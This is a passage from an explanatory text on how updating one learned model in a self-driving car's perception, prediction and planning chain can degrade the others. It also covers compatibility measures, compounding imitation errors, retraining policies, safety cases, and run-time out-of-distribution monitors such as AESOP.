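The approximation error rises when the new output requires a kind of downstream model that the engineers aren't using. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places each example at a point in a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. After the update, the points are closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so a line separates them less well than it separated the old, less accurate points.

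The estimation error rises when the downstream model could represent the right answer but has too few examples to learn it. In the paper's illustration, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries. The improved points require a more complicated curve, which the model can't learn from its six training examples.

### An experiment with stereo cameras

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. It takes images from two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. This difference, in pixels, is the disparity *d*, and the object's distance is C/*d*, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. One network estimates the disparity of every pixel, a fixed formula converts the disparities into three-dimensional points, and two other networks use the points and the images to detect cars and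 pedestrians.

They trained two versions of the disparity network on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The old version learned to minimise errors in distance, and the new one errors in disparity. The new version did better on the test for this model, with an average disparity error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors on the new version's output, using two designs for each, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better. The last column shows the score when the detectors received the true disparities.

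| Downstream detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but that detector's score for boxes viewed from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

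Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to the upstream error. Most cars in the recordings are fairly far away, where the new network was less accurate. Suppose the distance in metres is 400 divided by the disparity in pixels. At 10 metres the disparity is 40 pixels, and an error of one pixel moves the point by about 25 centimetres. At 40 metres the disparity is 10 pixels, and the same error moves the point by about 4 metres. A network trained to minimise disparity errors gives these two errors equal weight, whereas one trained to minimise distance errors gives the second much more weight.

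The new network may not have been an improvement at all, since it scored better on a measure that its training favoured and that matters little for the car. But a team faces this situation when it owns one model and has one number to improve.

The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity network was more accurate, but the detectors were also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. Wu and colleagues suggest that this noise made it harder to learn the shape of a pedestrian. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new network raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

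Wu and colleagues conclude that the self-defeating improvement had disappeared, which is true if both systems use the restricted training set. But Point-RCNN gained nothing over the best version of the old system, which scored 34.42 with the old network and all the pedestrians in the training set. Frustum PointNet did gain, from 44.10 to 46.14. Engineers would have found this gain only if they had also changed the downstream training set, which is more than routine retraining involves. They would also have had to check whether the new detector could still find pedestrians beyond 20 metres.

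The drops in car detection are only about one point and could be due to chance, since the table gives one value for each combination, without a range over repeated training runs. All four car scores fell, counting the view from above, but they are not independent evidence because they all depend on the same pair of disparity networks. The seven-point loss for Point-RCNN is harder to explain as chance.

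### Two models that cover for each other

When a downstream model depends on two upstream models, the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss the upstream compatibility error. Sculley and colleagues had earlier warned that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors.

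Suppose a car brakes if either its camera detector or its lidar detector reports a pedestrian. The lidar detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the camera detector independently misses 20%, so both miss the same person in 2% of cases. A new camera detector misses only 12% of pedestrians, but it misses half of those that the lidar detector misses, perhaps because both have trouble with people partly hidden behind parked cars. Both detectors now miss the same person in 5% of cases.

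| | Old camera detector | New camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the camera detector | 20% | 12% |
| Missed by the lidar detector | 10% | 10% |
| Missed by both | 2% | 5% |

The camera detector has improved by eight percentage points, but the car now misses two and a half times as many pedestrians. Retraining a model that combines the two detectors' outputs would not help with the missed pedestrians, because neither detector reports them.

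### Counting the new errors

An average score doesn't show whether a new model makes errors on different cases from the old one. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures that compare the models case by case on the same test set. Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

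Suppose an old and a new detector process the same 10,000 pedestrians, with these results.

| | New detector finds them | New detector misses them |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found them | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old detector missed them | 600 | 400 |

The detection rate rises from 90% to 93%. BTC is 8,700 / 9,000, or 97%, and BEC is 400 / 700, or 57%. The new detector's 700 misses include 300 that the old one found, so the engineers who adapted the rest of the car to the old detector have never had to deal with those 300.

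Srivastava and colleagues found that new errors appear even without new data. They trained pairs of simple models to classify credit risk on the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Both models in a pair had an average accuracy of 70.5%, but BTC averaged 94.5% and BEC 78.3%. The BTC and BEC averages are hard to reconcile because both measures count the same newly wrong cases, yet the first implies that about 3.9% of all cases became wrong and the second about 6.4%. Either way, retraining moved some of the errors to different cases without reducing their number.

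They also simulated an update to a character-recognition model whose output feeds a check for company names that fraudsters have altered, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. The new model was trained on five times as many images, but a quarter of the labels for certain easily confused characters were wrong, such as zeros labeled "o". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%, and the estimated chance that the system would misread "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%. Accuracy on the capital letter Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although its labels contained no added errors.

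Checking accuracy by class isn't always enough. In another test, on film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues added wrong labels only to reviews of comedies. At some levels of noise, the new model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on comedies. An engineer would have missed this without checking comedies separately, whereas BTC and BEC don't require anyone to choose the groups in advance.

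One way to reduce new errors is to give extra weight in training to the examples that the old model got right. The loss for each of these examples becomes L + λL, where L is the usual training loss and λ sets the extra weight. In a test with mislabelled cars and trucks, this improved both accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below overall accuracy.

Low compatibility is not a fault in itself, because a much better detector may be worth some new mistakes. An old error that makes the car hit a pedestrian is as harmful as a new one that does. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the affected test cases may rarely occur in use. Compatibility measures are most useful for finding individual scenes that need a closer look.

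### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Later work supports the general pattern, although much of it concerns language models and other software outside robotics. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examines open-source projects that reuse pre-trained models and finds that small changes in an upstream model's output can break downstream components without any visible error. Its evidence concerns how such software fits together and is not enough to estimate how often updates cause failures. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes updated language models that do worse on tasks their predecessors handled reliably, and investigates transplanting parts of a network to restore the lost abilities without retraining.

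*Piccolo* (2026) gives a small example of how sensitive a model can be to its interface. Rearranging the inputs without changing the model raised its score on one test by 1.14 points and lowered it on another by 3.00. Further training on the same data raised one group of scores by 0.60 and lowered two others by 1.29 and 1.69.

A theoretical result in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) suggests a limit to what retraining can repair. A downstream developer who fine-tunes an upstream model (continues training it for a new purpose) can undo a restriction that the upstream developer built in, but the restriction still worsens the trade-off between performance and the downstream developer's own requirements. The result is only an analogy for the car, because the car's predictor depends on the detector's output and does not inherit the detector's model.

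People who work with a model also adapt to its errors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites research by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which teams of people and models performed much worse just after an update because the users' expectations no longer matched the model. Performance recovered as the users learned the model's new behaviour. The remote assistants and safety drivers who supervise a robotaxi could face the same problem after an update, even if the new software is better on average.

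### A new planner changes everyone's data

The planner is the last of the car's four models, so no other model uses its output directly. But its output determines where the car goes, and therefore which images the detector will receive next.

In Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone example, described earlier, the interaction models learned from cautious flights. They become dangerously inaccurate when the drone flies aggressively, although neither the models nor the city has changed. The example is hypothetical and includes no measurements.

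A car's predictor can have the same problem in a form that is harder to notice. Suppose the old planner changes lanes only when the nearest car in the next lane is at least four seconds behind. The recordings contain many cars two seconds behind in the next lane, and nearly all of them keep their speed, because the planner never pulled out in front of them. A new planner accepts gaps of two seconds, and many drivers in that position now brake. If the predictor receives only the other car's past track and not the planner's intention, the same input now leads to a different outcome, so the new planner has caused a concept shift. It has also caused a covariate shift, because it produces tracks of cars following much more closely than before.

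Retraining the predictor on drives with the new planner fits it to that planner, so the next planner update can cause the same problem again. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of dependence a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the world without being directly connected. In one of their examples, trading models at two investment companies react to price changes that the other causes. Robotaxis from two manufacturers on the same street could affect each other similarly.

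Since the drone's own decisions cause the shift, the drone can also limit it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the planner could avoid aggressive manoeuvres where the other models have little data. To do this, it would need an estimate of where each model is reliable, in a form it can use for planning. However, if the drone never flies aggressively, it won't collect the data that would make aggressive flight safe.

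### How one error leads to the next

A planner that learned from human drivers can cause such a shift by making a mistake. Its training data come from the positions that drivers normally reach. If the planner steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position that is rare in those data, where the planner is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on this effect in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let π* be the expert and π the learned policy, meaning the rule that chooses an action in each situation. Let ε be the average probability, in the situations that the expert encounters, that π chooses differently from the expert. A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

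J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the upper bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. If errors did not compound, the bound would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The cost of each step is at most 1, so a total of 100 means failure at every step, and the bound does not rule out any outcome in this case.

The worst case is possible because ε is an average over the steps. With an ε of 1% over 100 steps, the policy could be certain to make a mistake at the first step and make none at the others. If it never recovers from that mistake, it fails for the whole task. The table compares this case with milder assumptions for the same values of ε and T.

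| Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Errors do not compound | 1 |
| Each mistake costs at most five steps before full recovery | 5 |
| A published example in which later errors can cancel earlier ones | 29 |
| A 1% chance of a first mistake at every step, with no recovery | 37 |
| Worst case | 100 |

The second row comes from a related theorem, with ε measured in the situations the learned policy itself reaches. If the expert could take over after any mistake and limit its total cost to *u*, the extra cost is at most *u*Tε. The third row uses a formula from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction. The fourth row is calculated directly as 100 minus the sum of 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100. The results in the table range from 1 to 100,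 which shows that the ability to recover matters at least as much as the error rate.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's own drives. They then let the learned policy control the car, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each. They add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and repeat. The training data then include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. If recovering from a mistake adds little loss, the upper bound on the policy's total extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². In the experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

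The same procedure can help the other models adapt to a new planner. Engineers can run the planner in simulation or with a safety driver, record what each model receives, and add the recordings to that model's training set. The predictor's data needs almost no manual labeling because the recordings show where each road user went, but people still have to draw boxes around objects for the detector. On a real road, the first drives take place before any of the models have learned from the new data, so they need close supervision.

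### Can the penalty for long tasks be avoided?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the T² penalty is not inherent in learning from recorded demonstrations. The standard analysis uses the number of demonstrations to bound the average error per step, and any error can ruin the rest of the task. The paper instead analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. It shows that, if the policy applies the same rule at every step, the number of demonstrations bounds the difference between the learned policy and the expert over the whole task.

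Suppose the demonstrations are enough to limit the policy's chance of ever departing from the expert during the 100 steps to 1%. Even if the policy fails at every step after a departure, the expected extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, because it assumes the demonstrations guarantee only a 1% error at each step.

In Foster and colleagues' result, the extra cost grows in proportion to the task length T when each step can cost up to 1. It doesn't grow with T if the total cost has a fixed limit regardless of T. They tested this second prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer tasks did not make the learned policy worse, and in the game they slightly improved it.

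The result depends on assumptions that a self-driving car may not satisfy. The main results assume that the family of policies includes the expert's own policy. A human driver may react to a glance from a cyclist that the planner's inputs don't contain, so no planner with those inputs can match the driver. The expert must also always choose the same action in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert's choices vary, the T² penalty can remain when the loss at each step can be as high as 1, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They also accept that collecting the expert's corrections probably helps in practice, in ways that current theory explains poorly.

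More importantly, these theorems are about a learner that copies an expert in an environment with fixed rules. They don't cover a predictor trained on drives with one planner and then used with another. Even if the predictor is excellent on every drive in its training set, the new planner can produce situations that the set doesn't contain.

### Freezing versions and retraining the dependents

The simplest protection is to keep the old version of a model running for the models that depend on it. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping this frozen copy until engineers have fully checked the new version. But the old copy gradually becomes out of date, and engineers have to maintain both. In a car, running two detectors also uses scarce computing power. If the predictor relies on one detector and the planner on the other, the planner may receive contradictory positions. Frozen copies also don't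 prevent a new planner from affecting traffic.

Developers can also limit how much an update changes the interface. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a classifier's confidence scores so that, both before and after the update, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. This would have prevented problems like the miscalibrated distances, but it can't restore information that the new model no longer passes on.

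Engineers have to retrain the downstream models in the order of the chain, since each one depends on the final output of the models before it. It is harder to decide how often to retrain, because retraining an upstream model can harm the models that depend on it. *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, by Wang and Machida, compares two policies for a system with one upstream and one downstream model. The progressive policy is to retrain whenever either model falls below its required standard, while the conservative policy is to wait until the downstream model does, because its output is the system's output.

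Wang and Machida model the system as a Markov chain, which moves at random between four states defined by which of the two models currently meet their standards. They assume, for example, that the upstream model lasts 80 days on average and the downstream model 40 days, and that one in four upstream retrainings pushes a working downstream model below its standard. With these values, the system works 74.5% of the time under the progressive policy and 72.5% under the conservative one. The conservative policy does better if more than about two thirds of upstream retrainings harm the downstream model in this way. They assumed these values because they found no data on how quickly real models deteriorate, so the Markov chain is better for comparing policies than for predicting how often a real system will fail.

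### Testing the old and new models together

After retraining any of the models, engineers need to test the complete set that will run in the car. An old and a new version of each of the four models make 16 possible combinations. The manufacturer has to approve only the combination it will install, but testing a few of the others helps engineers find the cause of a problem. If the planned path gets worse with the new detector and recovers when the engineers restore the old one, the new detector's output caused the change, even if that detector scored better on its own test.

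Engineers can apply Srivastava and colleagues' measures to the whole system by replaying recorded drives through the old and new versions and counting the scenes that only the old version handled acceptably. The number of scenes limits how rare a failure the test can rule out. If the new version causes no new failures in 3,000 scenes, the true rate could still just about be one in 1,000, because a version with that rate would get through all 3,000 without a new failure about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

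Recordings also stop being valid once the new version would have driven differently. If it brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded cyclist doesn't react, and every later camera image comes from the wrong position. Ross and colleagues make the general point that, when an environment's rules are unknown and complex, the only way to find out which situations a policy reaches is to run it. Running it in a simulator requires models of how other road users react, which may themselves have been trained on traffic around the old planner. Supervised driving on real roads avoids this problem but covers far fewer situations.

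### Reusing parts of the safety argument

The update also affects the safety case, because the evidence in it describes the old model. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues) reports that under current practice, retraining a model means repeating the whole assessment. The assessment has to be repeated because even a small change in the training data can alter a model in ways that engineers can't predict. This repetition makes frequent updates expensive and gives manufacturers a reason to delay useful ones.

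Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, in which engineers keep the parts of a safety case that are still valid after a change and reassess the rest. The name refers to transfer learning, a technique that keeps most of a network's layers fixed and trains only some of them on new data. Their process has three stages. During initial development, engineers build the model, its safety case and monitors that check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, experts work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. Engineers then retrain the model if necessary and redo the affected parts.

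The analysis may show that no retraining is needed. For example, the manufacturer could instead restrict where the car operates and narrow the claims in the safety case to match. If the model has to recognise a new kind of object, the engineers must justify the new images and labels, but they may not need to reassess the old images or the fixed layers.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring part of an incrementally trained model. Even when some layers stay fixed, the old test results may no longer apply, because the retrained layers can use the same features differently and produce new errors on old images. Engineers can keep the evidence that people labelled the old images correctly, but they have to test the finished model on those images again.

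The proposal also covers only one model and its safety case, but in the stereo-camera experiment the harm appeared in models downstream of the one that changed. An impact analysis for a car would therefore have to include every model that receives the changed output, directly or through another model. If the update makes the car drive differently, the analysis would have to include the upstream models as well.

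## How can engineers tell at run time which model is outside its training data?

Engineers know when they update a model but not when a car will first encounter a street sweeper, so the car needs monitors that check its models' inputs and outputs while it drives. The most common kind is the OOD detector, which computes a score for how much an input differs from a model's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

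### From a distance to an alarm

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a change of light alters nearly every pixel. Many detectors compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, and inputs with similar content usually get similar lists. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use such a detector in AESOP, a safety system for drones and cars. Engineers first store the embeddings e₁, …, e_N of N observations from ordinary operation. For a new observation with embedding e, the simplest version of the score is

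s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The maximum selects the stored observation most similar to the new one, and the minus sign makes the score rise as the similarity falls. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the stored ones were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new observation at (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. One at (−0.6, 0.8) has cosines of −0.6 and 0, so its score is 0, which means it is much more unusual.

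Engineers set the threshold by scoring each stored observation against all the others and choosing the lowest value that at least 95% of the scores fall at or below. About 5% of ordinary observations will then raise a false alarm, provided they resemble the stored ones. The calculation includes no hazards, so engineers can't tell from it how many hazards the detector will catch.

Sinha, Elhafsi and their co-authors tested several anomaly detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The anomalies included a billboard showing a stop sign and a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights, both of which can mislead a car.

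| Method | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, on the car's object detector | Camera images | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | Camera images | 89% | 10% |
| Embeddings from CLIP, an image and text model | Camera images | 86% | 5% |
| Embeddings from Mistral, a language model | Correct list of the objects in the scene | 95% | 5% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the training average, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. It caught fewer than half of the anomalies. Mistral had the best result, 95%, but it received the list of objects from the simulator, so that figure doesn't include the errors of a real object detector.

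### Filters and wrappers

Hodge and colleagues divide OOD detectors into filters, which are part of the model they monitor, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter might raise an alarm when the model's highest class probability is below 0.5. It needs little extra computing, but its performance depends closely on the model's. AESOP's detector is a wrapper because it has its own embedding network. A wrapper can check inputs independently of the model, and engineers can design it to catch familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong. However, a wrapper often works with only one model, and engineers have to trade off its accuracy and speed against the model's.

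The boundary between filters and wrappers isn't sharp, and Hodge and colleagues list methods that use the highest class probability under both headings. For safety, it matters more whether the detector depends on the model's own features. If those features don't distinguish a street sweeper from a car, a filter that uses them can't either. A wrapper that works directly on the image might, though its own network could have the same weakness.

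Engineers can also train several networks for the same task and raise an alarm when they disagree. Hodge and colleagues consider this and a related technique, Monte Carlo dropout, insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but they accept both for testing a model before release and for less critical systems.

### What each monitor can catch

The earlier example of a street sweeper that the detector labels "car" shows why the position of a monitor matters. The table gives expected results, not test results, for four kinds of monitor in four situations.

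| Monitor | Sweeper labelled "car" | Car at night, boxed correctly | Pedestrian on a motorway | Pedestrian the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detector on camera images | Possible alarm | Needless alarm | Probably no alarm | Possible alarm |
| OOD detector on tracks | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if it considers class and road type together | No alarm |
| Camera compared with lidar | Probably no alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if the lidar software detects her |
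| Forecast compared with outcome | Alarm, if the sweeper's actual movement makes the plan worse | No alarm | Alarm, if her actual movement makes the plan worse | No alarm |

For the sweeper, only the image monitor can raise an alarm before the forecast goes wrong. An alarm for the whole image may still be of little use to the planner, because it doesn't identify which of twenty road users triggered it. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that computes a separate score for each object. The interface could attach that score to the object's track, so that the predictor and planner receive "car, unusual appearance" instead of "car".

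An alarm from the track monitor doesn't prove that the predictor is the source of the problem. The track may be unusual because a pedestrian really is walking along the motorway, or because the tracker has joined two people's positions into one path. If the image monitor's score is also above its threshold, a fault in the detector or tracker is more likely, but engineers still have to check.

The monitors also need to detect both sudden and gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must detect at once, with plant growth around an agricultural robot, which changes the robot's images over weeks. As the plants grow, there may be no single image unusual enough to raise an alarm.

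### Checking models and sensors against each other

Some monitors compare the outputs of several components instead of comparing one component's input with its training data. In their 2022 overview, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking a robot arm's learned grasp against one from a conventional method, or using another sensor to estimate whether the grasp will work.

Such a check can detect the timing fault described earlier, which raised the rate of disagreement between camera and lidar from 1% to 50%. A monitor could examine 20 patches of road in succession and raise an alarm if the sensors disagree on at least three. If disagreements are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1%, and the chance of an alarm during the fault is 99.98%.

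Disagreements probably cluster, for example where a wet road reflects the laser pulses. If disagreements still occurred on 1% of patches but came in runs of five, about 4% of normal 20-patch windows would raise an alarm, forty times as many as if the disagreements were independent. Engineers therefore need to set the threshold using continuous recordings, not shuffled examples.

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is faulty. A third source, such as radar, can help decide, but a majority vote fails if two of the three make the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues see promise in monitors that use extra sensors or compare modules, but warn that early versions often rely on rules of thumb, don't account for the robot's goal, or have no guarantee under distribution shift.

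### Weighing a forecast error by its effect on the plan

A wrong forecast of another vehicle's path often doesn't affect the autonomous car. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that the predictor expects to stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if that vehicle turns into the autonomous car's lane, but harmless if it turns the other way, in which case the monitor should not raise an alarm.

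The monitor uses their planner's cost function, a formula that gives each possible plan a number. The cost includes the time to a possible collision, the distance to other road users, comfort and progress. The monitor works in four steps.

1. The predictor draws M possible futures for each road user.
2. The planner computes the cost of its plan in each future, and the monitor sorts these costs from lowest to highest.
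3. As the car drives, the monitor computes the cost of what has actually happened.
4. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the cost in position M − n of the sorted list, where engineers choose n.

Suppose engineers want an alarm when the actual cost is in the top 5% of the costs that the predictor's forecasts imply. The chance that random sampling triggers an alarm when the cost is not in the top 5% is at most

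Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i),

where p is 0.05 and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. With n = 0 and 59 futures, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The corresponding limit on missed alarms is 100% minus this figure, or 95.2%, which is useless. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their proof, since both kinds of error were low in their experiments.

They tested the monitor with a predictor called Trajectron++ on 260 driving scenarios from the nuPlan data set. People had labelled 2,568 forecast periods by comparing plots of the forecasts and the true paths, and 3.5% contained an error that mattered. The table compares the monitor with four others. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

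| Basis for the alarm | AUROC | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost compared with forecast costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| An earlier statistical test for rising costs | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Short time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| A collision is possible if the other driver tries to cause one | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Actual path was unlikely according to the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

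The last monitor did worst because it also raised alarms for surprising movements that didn't affect the car. On recordings of safe human driving, it flagged 58.5% of forecast periods, while the plan-aware monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Farid and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold on the test data. When they instead used the formula to set a threshold meant to keep missed errors below 5%, the monitor missed 13.9% of them. The people who labelled the data had a broader idea of a harmful error than "the top 5% of costs".

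Most alarms were false even at the best threshold. About 90 of the 2,568 periods contained a harmful error, and the monitor caught about 83 of them. It also raised about 208 false alarms, so 29% of its alarms were real.

The monitor takes less than a tenth of a millisecond because the planner has already computed the costs. It identifies which road user caused an alarm, but not which model. If the sweeper backs towards the car, an engineer must still check whether the predictor would have done better with the right class. The monitor computes the "actual" cost from the car's own perception, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses adds nothing to it. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) proposes another measure, based on regret, for finding the forecast errors that affect the whole system.

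### Five monitors and their false alarms

A car with four learned models and a sensor check might have five monitors. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

If the monitors together raise false alarms on about 5% of inputs, a system that processes ten inputs a second will have about one false alarm every two seconds. To cut the combined rate to 1%, engineers would have to set each monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.2%, and each would then miss more hazards.

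Another option is to act only when several monitors agree. Suppose all five monitors can detect a hazard, and each independently misses it 20% of the time.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor raises an alarm | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| At least two do | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| All five do | Almost none | 67% |

Requiring two alarms would miss nearly all sweepers, because only the image monitor can detect them. The other four monitors raise an alarm only by chance, and at least one of them does so 3.9% of the time, so the rule catches only about 3% of sweepers instead of 80%. Voting among monitors is better suited to hazards that affect many models than to a mismatch between models, which may affect the inputs of only one.

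If the five monitors were perfectly correlated, so that they always raised their alarms together, the false-alarm rate would be 1% instead of 4.9%, but they would miss 20% of the hazards under any of the three rules. Farid and colleagues combined four monitors, so their results can be compared with those expected from independent monitors.

| Rule | False alarms, measured | False alarms, if independent | Missed errors, measured | Missed errors, if independent |
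|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four raises an alarm | 15.2% | 21.5% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| All four do | 1.5% | 0.0005% | 61.6% | 81% |

The first combination missed about one harmful error in 11, compared with the one in 200 expected if its monitors failed independently. The four monitors probably often failed together because they all judged the same forecasts from the same perception data. Engineers therefore need evidence that monitors fail independently before multiplying their miss rates in a safety calculation.

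False alarms are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. Uber's test car in Tempe had a braking delay because of them, and Zoox had to recall cars that could brake needlessly hard. At its best threshold, the plan-aware monitor raised about 2.5 false alarms for each real one. Stopping at every alarm would reduce total harm only if a stop prevented more than about 2.5 times as much harm in a real case as it caused in a false one. Slowing down gently does less harm when the alarm is false, so the car can do it on weaker evidence.

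### The detector's own training distribution

A learned OOD detector also has a training distribution, and it can fail when the car leaves that distribution. In the CARLA tests of AESOP, the detector with CLIP embeddings had a false-alarm rate of 5% when its stored images came from the same routes as the test images. When Sinha and colleagues stored only images from routes that never passed an anomalous object, the false-alarm rate on the test routes rose to 57%, because small visual differences in a new street were enough to exceed the threshold. The share of anomalies that the detector caught also rose, from 86% to 99%.

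The car's driving models may have worked well on those routes, but the monitor was outside its training data. A passenger could not have told its alarms from justified ones.

Storing more data helps most when the data is varied. In text-based tests with warehouse robots, cars and aircraft, AESOP became more accurate as its stored observations covered a larger share of ordinary objects and situations. Adding more observations of the same kinds brought diminishing gains.

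Hodge and colleagues point out that detectors trained on labelled OOD examples may also miss kinds of unfamiliar data that were not in their training set. They cite a study of 20 detection methods in which performance fell clearly when the training labels contained errors, and many of the methods could not separate misclassified ordinary inputs from OOD ones.

A monitor can also contain several models, with one model's output feeding another. One version of AESOP's detector runs an object detector and then computes an embedding from the list of objects. In the simulator, that object detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs", which would make a normal junction look like the billboard anomaly.

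Updating a model can invalidate its monitor. A filter that uses the model's features has to be recalibrated after the model is retrained because the features change, even if the roads stay the same. Hodge and colleagues therefore say that the OOD detector and the safety case may need updating along with the model. They also recommend giving the detector a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. Engineers can test the detector on places, seasons and objects that they kept out of its development.

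### What should the car do after an alarm?

The best response depends on which model is in doubt. If the image detector is unreliable, the car can rely more on lidar and radar. If only the predictor is unreliable, the car still has each road user's current position, so the planner can allow for a wider range of movements and leave more room. If a learned planner is unreliable, a conventional one can take over using the same object tracks.

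Slowing down helps in all three cases. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but only 10 metres from 10 m/s. But a full stop can be dangerous, especially in a motorway lane. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point in their 2022 overview. After an alarm, the delivery drone could land or continue with reduced capability, but engineers would have to make sure it didn't land on a busy road while its sensing was limited.

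The car can also refer the question to a person, who may recognise a street sweeper immediately. But the person takes time to answer and can be wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin was about the school bus.

AESOP puts a similar question to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the language model receives a description of the scene and either chooses among prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field, or lets the drone continue. Its answer may take seconds, and by then the drone could be unable to reach a landing site. The planner therefore computes a path to each available fallback and keeps the paths identical until the latest time the answer could arrive. The drone follows this shared path, usually slowing down, so all the choices are still possible when the answer arrives.

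In all 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP reached the landing area that the language model chose. An earlier method that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

The 100% figure covers the flying but not the decision. In a separate text-based test, GPT-4 reasoning step by step decided correctly in 90% of cases, but it let the aircraft continue in 11% of the dangerous ones. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in measurements with the drone's hardware, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason step by step, and the less accurate GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would fly 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Newer language models may be faster and more accurate, but the planner still needs a reliable upper limit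 on the waiting time.

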